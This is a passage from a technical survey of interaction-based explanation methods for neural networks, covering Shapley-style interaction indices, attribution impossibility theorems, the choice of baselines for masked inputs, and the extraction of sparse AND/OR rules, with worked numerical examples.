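The value for each set of $s$ variables is its own dividend plus a share $c_{s,r}$ of the weight of every rule that contains it and has an order $r$ above the cap. Shares can be negative. With a cap of 2, the share of an order-3 rule is 1/2 for a pair and −1/6 for a single variable. The order-3 rule here has weight 3, so it adds 1.5 to each pair and subtracts 0.5 from each variable. This gives 3.5 for {b, c}, 1.5 for both {a, b} and {a, c}, 0.5 for a, and −0.5 for both b and c.

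For the eleven workers, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to define the payoff. But it predicts that a person working alone produces 0.95, when the true output is 0. The result also depends on the weights $\mu$. With eleven variables, Faith-Shap weights a masked input that keeps one variable 126 times as much as one that keeps five. Uniform weights give a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which isn't efficient. So the "best fit" also depends on a preference about which masked inputs to fit most accurately.

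### The three-input example compared

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* proves that the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices both reassign the dividends to other sets. Faith-Shap's formula does the same. In the table, the Shapley interaction index appears with ordinary Shapley values for the single variables.

| | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c | Sum |
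|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | – | 12.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | – | 6 |

The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap agree on pairs here only because there are three variables. A rule of order 4 with weight 1 would give each of its pairs 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index, 3/10 under Faith-Shap and 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor.

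Only the top row works as a set of AND rules. We can see what goes wrong with the others by using each row to predict the score, adding up its numbers for every set that is fully present. The third column shows a cruder way to respect the cap, which deletes the order-3 rule and changes nothing else.

| Variables kept | Network | AND rules up to order 2 | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
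| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| a, c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| b, c | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| a, b, c | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Deleting the rule leaves seven of the eight predictions exact, but the prediction for the full input, the one people most want explained, is off by 3. Shapley-Taylor is off by 1 on each pair. Faith-Shap spreads the error most evenly, with 0.5 on every input except the first and last, but it assigns b a negative effect although b alone does not change the network's score. With either capped index, a reader who took the pair term for {a, b} as an AND rule would wrongly expect a and b to reinforce each other when c is masked.

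If the cap rises to $n$, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both become the dividends. The Shapley interaction index doesn't, because it doesn't depend on the cap, so its value for {b, c} stays at 3.5. The dividends can satisfy efficiency, the recursive axiom and interaction distribution together because they have a separate number for every set, so the conflict between the axioms comes from the cap.

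### Interactions from gradients

For networks with continuous inputs, another family of methods follows the gradient and masks nothing outright. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to its actual value $x$ and adds up each variable's effect along the way:

$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}} = \int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(z(t)\bigr)\,(x_i - b_i)\, dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,b + t\,x,$$

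where $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of the model's output with respect to variable $i$.

Integrated Hessians, which Joseph Janizek and colleagues introduced in 2021, apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to the attributions from the first. The result for input features $i$ and $j$ measures how much $j$ contributes to the attribution of $i$.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows a flaw in Integrated Hessians using the function $f(x) = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$. Take $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. The first variable adds 1 by itself, the second adds nothing by itself, and together they bring the score to 10, so the interaction is 9. Integrated Hessians assigns 2 to the first variable alone, 4 to the second alone and 2 to each direction of the interaction. The total of 10 is right, but the method assigns 5 of the 9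 units of interaction to the individual variables. Its use is also limited in practice by its need for second derivatives, which vanish in standard ReLU networks because those networks are piecewise linear.

Archipelago, by Michael Tsang and colleagues (2020), avoids the problem by using discrete versions of mixed derivatives.

### Hierarchical efficiency

Someone who has already seen an attribution may want the interactions to refine it and not replace it. Baniecki and colleagues give this wish a definition. Let $\varphi_{j \to i}$ be the influence of variable $j$ on the attribution of variable $i$, and $\varphi_{i \to i}$ the effect of $i$ alone. The interactions are hierarchically efficient if they add back up to the attribution:

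$$\phi_i = \varphi_{i \to i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \varphi_{j \to i}.$$

Shapley-Taylor passes if each member of a pair receives half of the pair's number. In the small network, a gets $1 + \frac{1}{2}(1+1) = 2$ and b gets $0 + \frac{1}{2}(1+3) = 2$, which are their Shapley values. This holds in general because a rule of order $t$ divides its weight equally among $\binom{t}{2}$ pairs, and each member belongs to $t-1$ of them. Each member therefore receives $\frac{1}{2}(t-1)/\binom{t}{2} = 1/t$ of the weight, the same share as in the Shapley value.

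Faith-Shap also passes, with $0.5 + \frac{1}{2}(1.5+1.5) = 2$ for a. The raw Shapley interaction index fails, since its total for a would be $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$. The version with corrected single terms, called n-Shapley values, does pass. Integrated Hessians also pass, but with respect to integrated gradients: in the example above, the first variable's 2 + 2 equals its integrated gradient of 4. A method can therefore satisfy hierarchical efficiency and still misplace more than half of an interaction, because the property guarantees only that two explanations are consistent with each other, not that either one isolates what the variables do together.

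Baniecki and colleagues propose a construction that keeps individual effects separate. They hold variable $i$ present, treat its attribution as the payoff of a new game among the other variables, and compute Shapley values in that game. In the small network, b's attribution is 0 when b is present alone, 0 with a, 1 with c and 2 with both. The influence of c on b's attribution is 1.5 and that of a is 0.5, which are half the Shapley-Taylor numbers for {b, c} and {a, b}. Two variables influence each other's attributions equally when those attributions are Shapley values, but the influences can differ with gradient-based attributions, and halving a pair's number cannot show that difference.

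Splitting each dividend equally between the variables is also open to dispute. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) keeps the dividends but divides each one according to how the interaction builds up as the variables move gradually from baseline to final value. On a data set of German credit applicants, this changed the ranking of the variables in 12.3% of cases.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

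All these indices satisfy efficiency and linearity, or are meant to. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue that the two properties can be a liability for attributions. They call a method complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. They call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-variable functions, each variable gets the attribution of its own function. This is a weaker condition than Shapley's linearity axiom. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear in this sense.

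The theorem is about predicting what the model does near an input $x$. Suppose that a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Someone answers from the attribution alone, possibly with some randomness. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the score rises, and sensitivity is the probability when it falls, each taken for the worst model of that kind. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method

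$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so nobody can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

They assume that the variable is continuous around $x$, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet the last condition.

We can see why the theorem holds from a model that depends only on income. Linearity and completeness together force income's attribution to be the score at $x$ minus the average score on the baseline. If the baseline is an income of zero with a score of 1, and the applicant's score is 2, the attribution is +1. This is true whether the score is rising or falling with income at $x$, because two points on a curve don't determine its slope. More generally, one can change the score curve far from $x$ to produce any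 attribution without changing it near $x$.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard data sets and tested whether the attributions could show which direction to change a feature and whether the model is sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images. The researchers recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it.

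Complete and linear attribution methods exist, but the theorem shows that their output is not enough to answer certain questions. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Whether the argument extends to a full list of AND rules also depends on the question. The theorem covers explanations with one number per variable. But for the income model, the full list is the constant 1 and a rule of weight +1, which reveal the slope no better than the attribution does. With $n$ variables, the list depends only on the network's outputs at $2^n$ points, and two networks that agree on those points can differ everywhere else, so the list can't be used to predict what a small raise would do for the applicant.

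The full list of interactions can answer questions about masking. Each variable then has only two values, its own and the baseline, so there are no untested values nearby at which the network could behave differently. The list gives the exact score for every combination, whereas attributions still fail, as in the example of the three networks with Shapley values of 2, 2 and 2. Computing the full list in effect follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it involves querying the model on every masked input. A capped index loses part of this advantage because it no longer determines all the masked outputs.

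Other work has responded by changing the form of the explanation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its own impossibility result, in which ordinary attributions fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. By contrast, it describes the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as a limit on capturing complex models. This overstates the difference, because their counterexamples are simple too. But its complaint that they offer little guidance on what to build next is partly fair, and scores for groups are a step towards interactions.

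*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. It first defines explanations for functions that equal 1 inside some region and 0 outside, then adds these up to explain a general model. The theorem doesn't apply to this method because its assumptions aren't met, but that alone doesn't show that the method answers the applicant's question.

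*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. The result therefore concerns retraining, and doesn't rule out a list of rules that is exact for one trained network.

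## What it means for an input to be absent

A player can stay out of a game, but a network built for six words always receives six inputs. Someone therefore has to choose baseline values to replace missing words, and this choice changes the rules, even for a network that only multiplies two numbers.

We can explain the output of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ first with a baseline of 0 for both variables and then with a baseline of −1.

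| Variables kept | Score, baseline 0 | Weight, baseline 0 | Score, baseline −1 | Weight, baseline −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With a baseline of 0, the explanation is a single rule that adds 1 when both variables are present. With a baseline of −1, it is a constant of 1, plus −2 for each variable and 4 for the pair. Each explanation exactly matches the four masked outputs for its own baseline, so universal matching gives no reason to prefer either. The Shapley value of each variable also changes, from 0.5 to 0. The Harsanyi dividends are the only weights that match the masked outputs for a given baseline.

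### Replacements in use

Researchers use different replacements for different kinds of data, and each rests on an assumption about what carries no information.

- *The dataset mean.* This is a common choice for tables. It assumes that an average value tells the network nothing. For a yes-or-no column the average may be 0.4, a value that no real person has. In images, average values appear as grey patches, and the network may react to their edges.

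- *Zero.* This assumes that zero is neutral. In pictures of white digits on black, zero is the background colour, but in a photograph a black square can look like an object. In a column for capital gains, zero is a fact about the person.

- *A stand-in for a word.* *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) replaces words with the mask token of BERT, a language model that learned to fill in such gaps during its first training. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) also allows the embedding of another special token, an embedding being the vector that represents a token inside the network. For newer language models such as Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, Zhang and colleagues replace the embedding of every token in a phrase with a baseline embedding that is meant to carry no information. These methods keep the number of tokens the same,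 so the network still receives a sign that something stood there.

- *Feature blocks in an early layer.* Zhang and colleagues don't paint over the pixels of an image. They divide an early layer's output into a 5 × 5 grid, take the ten blocks with the strongest average activation as variables, and mask a block by writing the same fixed vector at each of its positions. This avoids drawing a visible patch, but it assumes that each block holds the information from its own part of the image and little from the neighbouring parts.

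- *Points moved to a centre.* For three-dimensional shapes, the 2024 work on learning dynamics moves the points of a masked cluster to that cluster's own centre. Zhang and colleagues move them to the centre of the whole object. The first method removes the shape of a motorbike's wheel but leaves a trace of its position, whereas the second removes the position as well. "The wheel is absent" therefore means something different in the two studies.

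### Is the simplest list the right one?

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?*, propose to judge a baseline by the rules it produces. They start from a function that contains a single pattern:

$$f(x) = w \prod_{i \in S} (x_i - \delta_i).$$

Setting any variable to its $\delta_i$ makes the whole product zero. With the $\delta_i$ as baselines, the explanation is therefore one rule on the set $S$. To see what other baselines $b_i$ do, write each factor as $(x_i - b_i) + (b_i - \delta_i)$ and multiply out. The weight of each subset $T$ of $S$ is then

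$$I(T) = w \prod_{i \in T} (x_i - b_i) \prod_{i \in S \setminus T} (b_i - \delta_i).$$

If the baseline $b_i$ equals $\delta_i$, every set without $i$ gets a weight of zero. Each wrong baseline removes that restriction and doubles the number of possible rules, so $m$ wrong baselines can split one rule into up to $2^m$ rules. The additional rules have a lower order than the original.

In one example, the inputs are 3 and 4, and their correct baselines $\delta_i$ are 2 and 3. Using 1 as the baseline for both turns a single rule of weight $w$ into a constant of $2w$, single-variable weights of $-4w$ and $-3w$, and a pair weight of $6w$. The Shapley values change from $w/2$ for each input to $-w$ for the first and 0 for the second.

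Ren, Zhou and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor to conclude that the best baselines are those that leave the fewest salient rules. This is convincing for a function that really is one product, but the baselines that leave the fewest rules may not represent absence. Take $x_1(x_2 + 1)$ at $(1, 1)$. With baselines of zero there are two rules, $x_1$ alone and the pair, each with weight 1. Changing the baseline for $x_2$ to −1 leaves only the pair, with weight 2. The criterion therefore favors −1, but if $x_2$ is someone's number of children, that value is impossible and 0 is a sensible baseline.

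They also measured how well common replacements remove effects from real images. They masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They then added up the absolute weights that remained, subtracted the total for an image of white noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A lower result means the replacement removes effects better.

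| Replacement | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Dataset mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values drawn to fit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero did worst on the digits, even though it seems the natural choice for images with a black background. The masked digits had larger total effects than the originals, even after the subtraction. The mean did well on digits but worst on photographs. These figures are rough, with 20 images per data set, but they are a good reason not to judge a baseline by eye.

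### Learning the baseline

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* treats the baseline as something to optimise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start each baseline at the variable's mean over the data set, or at zero for handwritten digits.
2. Compute the weights of all the rules and add up their absolute values.
3. Adjust the baselines to reduce that total.
4. Keep the squared distance between each baseline and its starting value within 0.01 of the variable's variance, which allows a move of at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

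Each baseline has its own full list of rules, which exactly matches the network's outputs on inputs masked with that baseline. Changing the baseline changes only the sizes of the weights.

Without the fourth step, the procedure could produce a trivial explanation. The weights always sum to the score of the full input, so the sum of their absolute values can't be smaller than the absolute value of that score. One way to reach this minimum is to set each variable's baseline to its actual value. Masking a variable then changes nothing, every rule has weight zero, and the explanation is a single constant.

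The researchers tried the method on a data set for detecting commercials in television news, using a five-layer network and 20 randomly chosen samples. They rescaled the weights so that the largest in each list was 1. Fewer rules had considerable weights with learned baselines than with mean baselines. They also counted the rules needed to account for 70% of the effects, and this number fell as learning went on.

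A method that minimises the total weight should produce this result, so the result isn't evidence that the learned values represent absence any better. Moving the baselines by a tenth of a standard deviation or less visibly changed the list, which shows how sensitive the rules are to the baselines.

Nobody can add up all the rules for an image with many variables, so Ren, Zhou and colleagues instead penalise low-order effects, because wrong baselines create surplus rules of low order. They unmask a few variables at random, record how much the score changes when one more variable appears, and adjust the baselines to make such changes small. With only $m$ other variables visible, no rule of order higher than $m + 1$ can contribute. The penalty can also remove real low-order effects. If "awful" lowers a review's score by itself, the penalty favours a baseline that lowers it just as much, and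 the word's effect disappears from the explanation.

The researchers tested the method on 100 invented functions whose variables are 0 or 1. It found the correct baseline for at least 98% of the variables, but any answer within 0.5 of the truth counted as correct, so guessing would have done fairly well. In another test on invented functions, all of its Shapley values were correct, compared with 83% for zero baselines and 73% for mean baselines. But the researchers took the correct answers from the simplest set of rules for each function, so the test relies on the principle in dispute.

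For a network trained on census records, they point out that their baselines made occupation come out as more important than marital status, which they find "somewhat consistent with our life experience". This is weak support for the baselines, because the network may well have relied on marital status. They also acknowledge that their method takes a lot of computation.

### Inputs unlike the training data

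A deeper objection, which applies to every fixed baseline, is that the network never trained on most of the masked inputs. A ten-word sentence gives 1,024 of them, and only one is the original sentence. The rules may therefore describe how the network behaves on strange inputs rather than how it reads normal ones.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant regions of a scan shifted the network's predictions towards "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. One can measure this bias by how far the overall mix of predicted classes moves when features are masked.

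Such a bias creates rules. Suppose that a network's score for "tumour" is 3 on a full scan, 1 when a patch of ordinary tissue is masked, and −2 whenever the tumour is masked. The rule for the tumour alone then has weight 3, and the rule for the tumour and the patch together has weight 2. The second rule correctly predicts the effect of masking, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that the network detects signs of disease in the ordinary tissue.

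*Don't be fooled* (2023) adds that unnatural inputs leave room for deliberate deception. A lender's network could discriminate when it scores real applicants but switch to a harmless formula whenever an input looks masked. Let $d$ be the difference this makes to one applicant's score. Only the score of the full input contains $d$, so in the list of AND rules all of $d$ goes to the rule that needs every variable. The Shapley values divide $d$ equally among the $n$ variables, and a share of $d/n$ is easy to miss. A full list of rules would show a suspiciously large weight at the highest order, but it wouldn't reveal which variable the lender had used to discriminate.

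### Averaging over plausible replacements

A method can average the network's score over many replacements instead of using one fixed value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes marginal from conditional replacement. Marginal replacement draws the missing values from the data set without regard to the values that remain. Conditional replacement draws them from cases that fit the remaining values.

Marginal replacement is simple but can combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 12 and a doctorate. It also requires more computation. With 100 draws for each masked input, ten variables need about 100,000 runs of the network instead of 1,024. Marginal replacement also reduces sparsity, because the dividends are linear in the scores and averaging over replacements therefore averages the lists of rules. If half the draws in the multiplication example are $(0, 0)$ and half are $(-1,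 -1)$, the result is a constant of 0.5 and weights of −1, −1 and 2.5, instead of the single rule that a baseline of 0 gives.

Conditional replacement keeps the inputs realistic, but it requires a model of how all the variables depend on one another, which is hard to build for images and text. It can also produce rules about variables that the network ignores. Suppose that the network outputs $x_1$ and never uses $x_2$, but in the data the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. At $(1, 1)$, keeping only $x_2$ also fixes $x_1$ at 1, so the score rises from 0.5 to 1. The variable $x_2$ therefore gets a weight of 0.5, the same as $x_1$, and the pair gets −0.5. These rules describe the data as much as the network, which is a worse fault than unrealistic inputs for someone who wants to know what the network itself computes.

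### Replies to the objection

Ren, Zhou and colleagues reply that an input that looks odd to people need not produce odd features in a network. They report that white noise triggered far fewer salient rules than normal images did. Few images are less like the training data than white noise, so strangeness alone doesn't produce many salient rules. But their scores for zero baselines on digits show that some masks do leave large effects, so the reply has to be checked for each network and baseline.

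*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* suggests comparing networks and treating the rules found in only one of them as the out-of-distribution part. This can filter out the quirks of a single network, but not a reaction that both networks share. For example, two networks trained on the same scans might both respond to a grey patch as if it were healthy tissue.

Masking fewer words also makes the inputs less strange. In that paper's tests on the language model LLaMA, the input was usually the first 30 words of a document, and the researchers masked only ten chosen words, so even the "fully masked" input kept about 20 real words. However, the resulting rules hold only when those 20 words are present, and the effects of those words are included in the constant and the weights of the ten chosen words.

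## Adding OR rules and shortening the list

For a fixed baseline, there is only one exact list of AND rules, and it can be very long even when the network does something simple. Suppose a review contains the words "funny", "witty" and "charming", and the network adds 1 to its score if at least one of them is present. In the list of AND rules, each word gets a weight of +1. Any two words would then add 2, so each pair gets −1 to bring the total back to 1. When all three words are present, the weights of the single words and the pairs cancel out, so the triple gets +1. This takes seven rules, and ten interchangeable words would take 1,023.

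One OR rule on the three words, with weight +1, has the same effect. Conversely, if the phrase "take it easy" adds 2, one AND rule can represent this, while using only OR rules would take seven: +2 for each word, −2 for each pair and +2 for all three. A short list for a network that responds to both phrases and synonyms therefore needs both kinds of rule.

### Finding OR weights by removing words

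An OR rule switches off only when all of its variables are absent, so the natural starting point is the full input. If someone removes the variables in a set $M$, the OR rules that switch off are exactly those that lie wholly inside $M$. The drop in the score is the sum of their weights:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus M) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq M} I^{\text{or}}(S).$$

These equations have the same form as the matching equations for AND rules, with removed variables in place of kept ones and the drop in place of the score. The same step-by-step solution therefore works. For one variable, the OR weight is the drop when that variable alone disappears from the full input. For two, it is the drop from removing both, minus the two separate drops. In general, for any non-empty $S$,

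$$I^{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L).$$

Li and Zhang prove that no other OR weights match every masked output. Removing one or two of the three words of praise doesn't change the score, so the weights for each single word and each pair are zero. Removing all three lowers the score by 1, so the triple's weight is +1.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula is the Harsanyi dividend with present and absent exchanged. If the fully masked sentence is the input and the real words are the baseline values, the AND weights for this reversed problem are the original OR weights with the opposite sign. The sign flips because an OR rule of weight 1 equals a constant of 1 plus an AND rule of weight −1 that applies when all of its variables are absent.

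The AND weight for two words comes from sentences in which every other word is masked, while their OR weight comes from sentences in which every other word is intact. So low-order OR rules depend on more natural inputs than low-order AND rules.

The small network with three AND rules has these weights when one uses a single kind of rule:

| | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c | Sum | Sum of absolute weights |
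|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND rules only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| OR rules only | 4 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −3 | −5 | 3 | 6 | 28 |

Both lists give the right score on all eight masked inputs. The OR list is longer and has larger weights, so the AND list is the better description here.

### Splitting the score in two

To use both kinds of rule, Li and Zhang split every output into two parts, $v(T) = v_{\text{and}}(T) + v_{\text{or}}(T)$. They apply the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second. Each set of rules matches its own part exactly, so together they match the network. This is true of any split, however arbitrary, so the problem is to find one that gives a short list. They write the split as

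$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) + p(T), \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) - p(T).$$

The split starts at half and half, but any split is possible because each masked input has its own $p(T)$, which can be any number.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, set out the extraction in detail. Leaving aside their allowance for small errors, it goes as follows:

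1. Run the network on all $2^n$ masked inputs and record the scores.
2. Choose starting values for $p$, usually zero, and split each score.
3. Compute all the AND weights from one part and all the OR weights from the other.
4. Add up the absolute values of the weights.
5. Adjust $p$ to reduce that total, and repeat from step 3 until it stops falling.
6. Keep the rules whose absolute weights exceed a threshold.

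Minimising the total absolute weight is a substitute for minimising the number of rules, which is much harder. Lasso regression uses the same penalty because it tends to set small weights to exactly zero.

The earlier example of "dull" and "tedious", where either word lowers the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, shows the procedure at work. (An AND rule and an OR rule on a single word are the same thing, so the table combines them.)

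| | "dull" | "tedious" | both (AND) | either (OR) | Total absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND rules only | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 3 |
| Starting split, $p = 0$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Best split | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The absolute values of the weights in any list must total at least 1, because the weights themselves must sum to −1, the model's output on the full input minus its output on the masked one.

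The method has changed little since 2023. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) uses the same split and the same total, except that it omits the constant for the empty set.

### Allowing a small error

High-order weights are very sensitive to small changes in the network's outputs, because the weight of a rule of order $k$ is computed by adding and subtracting $2^k$ outputs. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* proves that if each output has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the weight has an error with variance $2^k\sigma^2$. At order 10, the standard deviation of the weight's error is 32 times that of a single output's error, so errors of about 0.01 in the outputs become errors of about 0.3 in the weight. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives the same reason for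 removing small errors before computing the rules.

Li and Zhang therefore allow the list a small error on each output. They replace $v(T)$ with $v(T) + e(T)$, limit the size of every $e(T)$, and choose the errors and $p$ together to minimize the total weight. Later work sets different limits on the errors. In the table, an input's range is $|v(N) - v(\emptyset)|$, the difference between its full and fully masked scores.

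| Work | Largest error allowed on each masked input |
|---|---|
| Li and Zhang, 2023 | 0.05 of the input's own range |
| *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, 2024 | 0.02 of the input's own range |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026 | 0.01 of the input's own range |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 0.02 of the mean range over many inputs |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | none |

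The 2026 limit, 0.02 of the mean range, isn't always stricter than the 2023 limit, 0.05 of an input's own range. If two reviews have ranges of 10 and 1, the 2023 limit allows errors of 0.5 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The mean range is 5.5, so the 2026 limit allows 0.11 on both. That is stricter for the first review but more than twice as loose for the second, where it amounts to 11% of the range. The 2023 limit can also be too strict. If a review contains equally strong praise and criticism, its full and fully masked scores may be the same. Its range is then zero and the limit allows no error, even though the scores for partly masked versions vary widely.

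The errors matter most when someone uses the list to predict the effect of masking a word. That effect is a difference between two scores, so the prediction can be wrong by up to twice the limit, or 10% of the range under the 2023 setting.

The error term removes whatever would take too much weight to describe with AND and OR rules. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* describes this as removing small signals that the rules cannot model, but the rules can model any signal exactly, and a fixed network usually gives the same output for the same input. Some of what is removed may be meaningless fluctuation, and some may be a real response that needs many rules.

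Zhang and colleagues (2026) also state the problem without the split. They choose the AND and OR weights directly, minimising the weights' total absolute value while keeping every prediction within the limit. Apart from the new limit, this is the same problem, because any set of weights defines a split. The triggered AND rules add up to one part and the triggered OR rules to the other.

The group had earlier refused to fit weights freely. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* argues that weights found by optimisation "usually lack sufficient support for their physical meanings", whereas Harsanyi dividends have a basis in game theory. The fitted AND weights are still Harsanyi dividends, but of $v_{\text{and}}$, a function found by optimisation, not of the network's own score.

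### Dropping weak rules

After the optimisation, many weights are small but not zero. The simplest solution is to drop the rules below a threshold, but researchers set it differently. Zhang and colleagues keep rules whose absolute weight exceeds their error limit. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* keeps those above 5% of the largest weight. Qin and colleagues rescale the absolute weights from 0 to 1 and keep those above 0.1. The numbers of salient rules in different studies therefore can't be compared directly, especially since some counts, such as those in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*, cover only AND rules.

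*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* instead prunes its AND rules greedily. At each step, it deletes the rule whose removal leaves the smallest total squared error over all masked inputs. The remaining rules keep their original weights.

Greedy pruning and a threshold can delete different rules. In a six-word sentence, a rule on one word affects the 32 masked inputs that contain the word, while a rule on all six words affects only the full sentence. Deleting a single-word rule of weight 0.5 from the exact list adds $32 \times 0.5^2 = 8$ to the total squared error. Deleting a six-word rule of weight 2.5 adds $2.5^2 = 6.25$. The greedy method would therefore delete the six-word rule first, although its weight is five times as large and the prediction for the full sentence would then be wrong by 2.5. A threshold of 1 would keep the six-word rule and delete the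 single-word rule.

To measure how much a pruned list still explains, the same paper compares the retained weights with the part of the full score that they leave out:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{S \in \Omega} |I(S)|}{\sum_{S \in \Omega} |I(S)| + \bigl|v(N) - \sum_{S \in \Omega} I(S)\bigr|},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of retained rules. This ratio can hide mistakes, because it considers only the full input and deleted rules can cancel out. In the seven-rule list for "funny", "witty" and "charming", delete the +1 for "funny" and the −1 for the other two words together. The ratio is still 100%, but the list now predicts 0 instead of 1 when "funny" appears alone.

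Zhang and colleagues use a better test, which covers every masked input. They keep the 100 largest rules, add a constant to correct the average error, and find that the list accounts for about 99.7% of the variance in the network's scores. The typical error is therefore small, about 5% of the scores' standard deviation. But with ten variables, the full input is only one of the 1,024 inputs tested, so this average is a poor guide to the error on the prediction most people want explained.

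### Several exact lists for one network

With both kinds of rule there are $2^{n+1}$ weights but only $2^n$ outputs to match, so more than one list can match the outputs exactly. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* illustrates this with a function of five variables, $x_1$ to $x_5$, that are each present or absent. The function can be written as four rules, each with weight +1: AND rules on $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$, $\{x_2, x_3\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$, and an OR rule on $\{x_4, x_5\}$. It can also be written as six AND rules, by replacing the OR rule with +1 for $x_4$, +1 for $x_5$ and −1 for the pair. The paper appeals to Occam's razor, on the grounds that people usually consider the simplest explanation the most faithful. The optimisation also favours the four-rule list, because its absolute weights add up to 4 rather than 6.

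But different exact lists can have the same penalty. Suppose that "warm" and "clever" each add 1 to a score. One list has a rule for each word, each with weight +1. Another has an AND rule and an OR rule on the pair, also with weight +1 each. It matches the same outputs because one word triggers only the OR rule, while two words trigger both. Both lists have two rules and a total weight of 2, but the words appear to act independently in the first list and to interact twice in the second. Using all four rules with a weight of 0.5 each also matches every output with a total weight of 2, so the penalty is the same for four rules as for two.

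Ties like this may help explain the result of an experiment in the same paper. The researchers explained a sentiment network, BERT, on the same sentence twice, changing only the starting values of $p$. They took the 100 strongest AND rules and the 100 strongest OR rules from each run and found an overlap of only 21%. With ten variables, two random selections of 100 sets would share about 10%. Even the five strongest rules differed between runs, so the mismatch was not limited to the weaker rules, many of which may have been too weak to matter.

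The paper attributes this to two local minima with similar totals. But the total absolute weight is a convex function of $p$, so every local minimum is also a global one. Either several lists tied for the lowest total, or the optimisation stopped before reaching it. Running the optimisation for longer would fix only the second problem.

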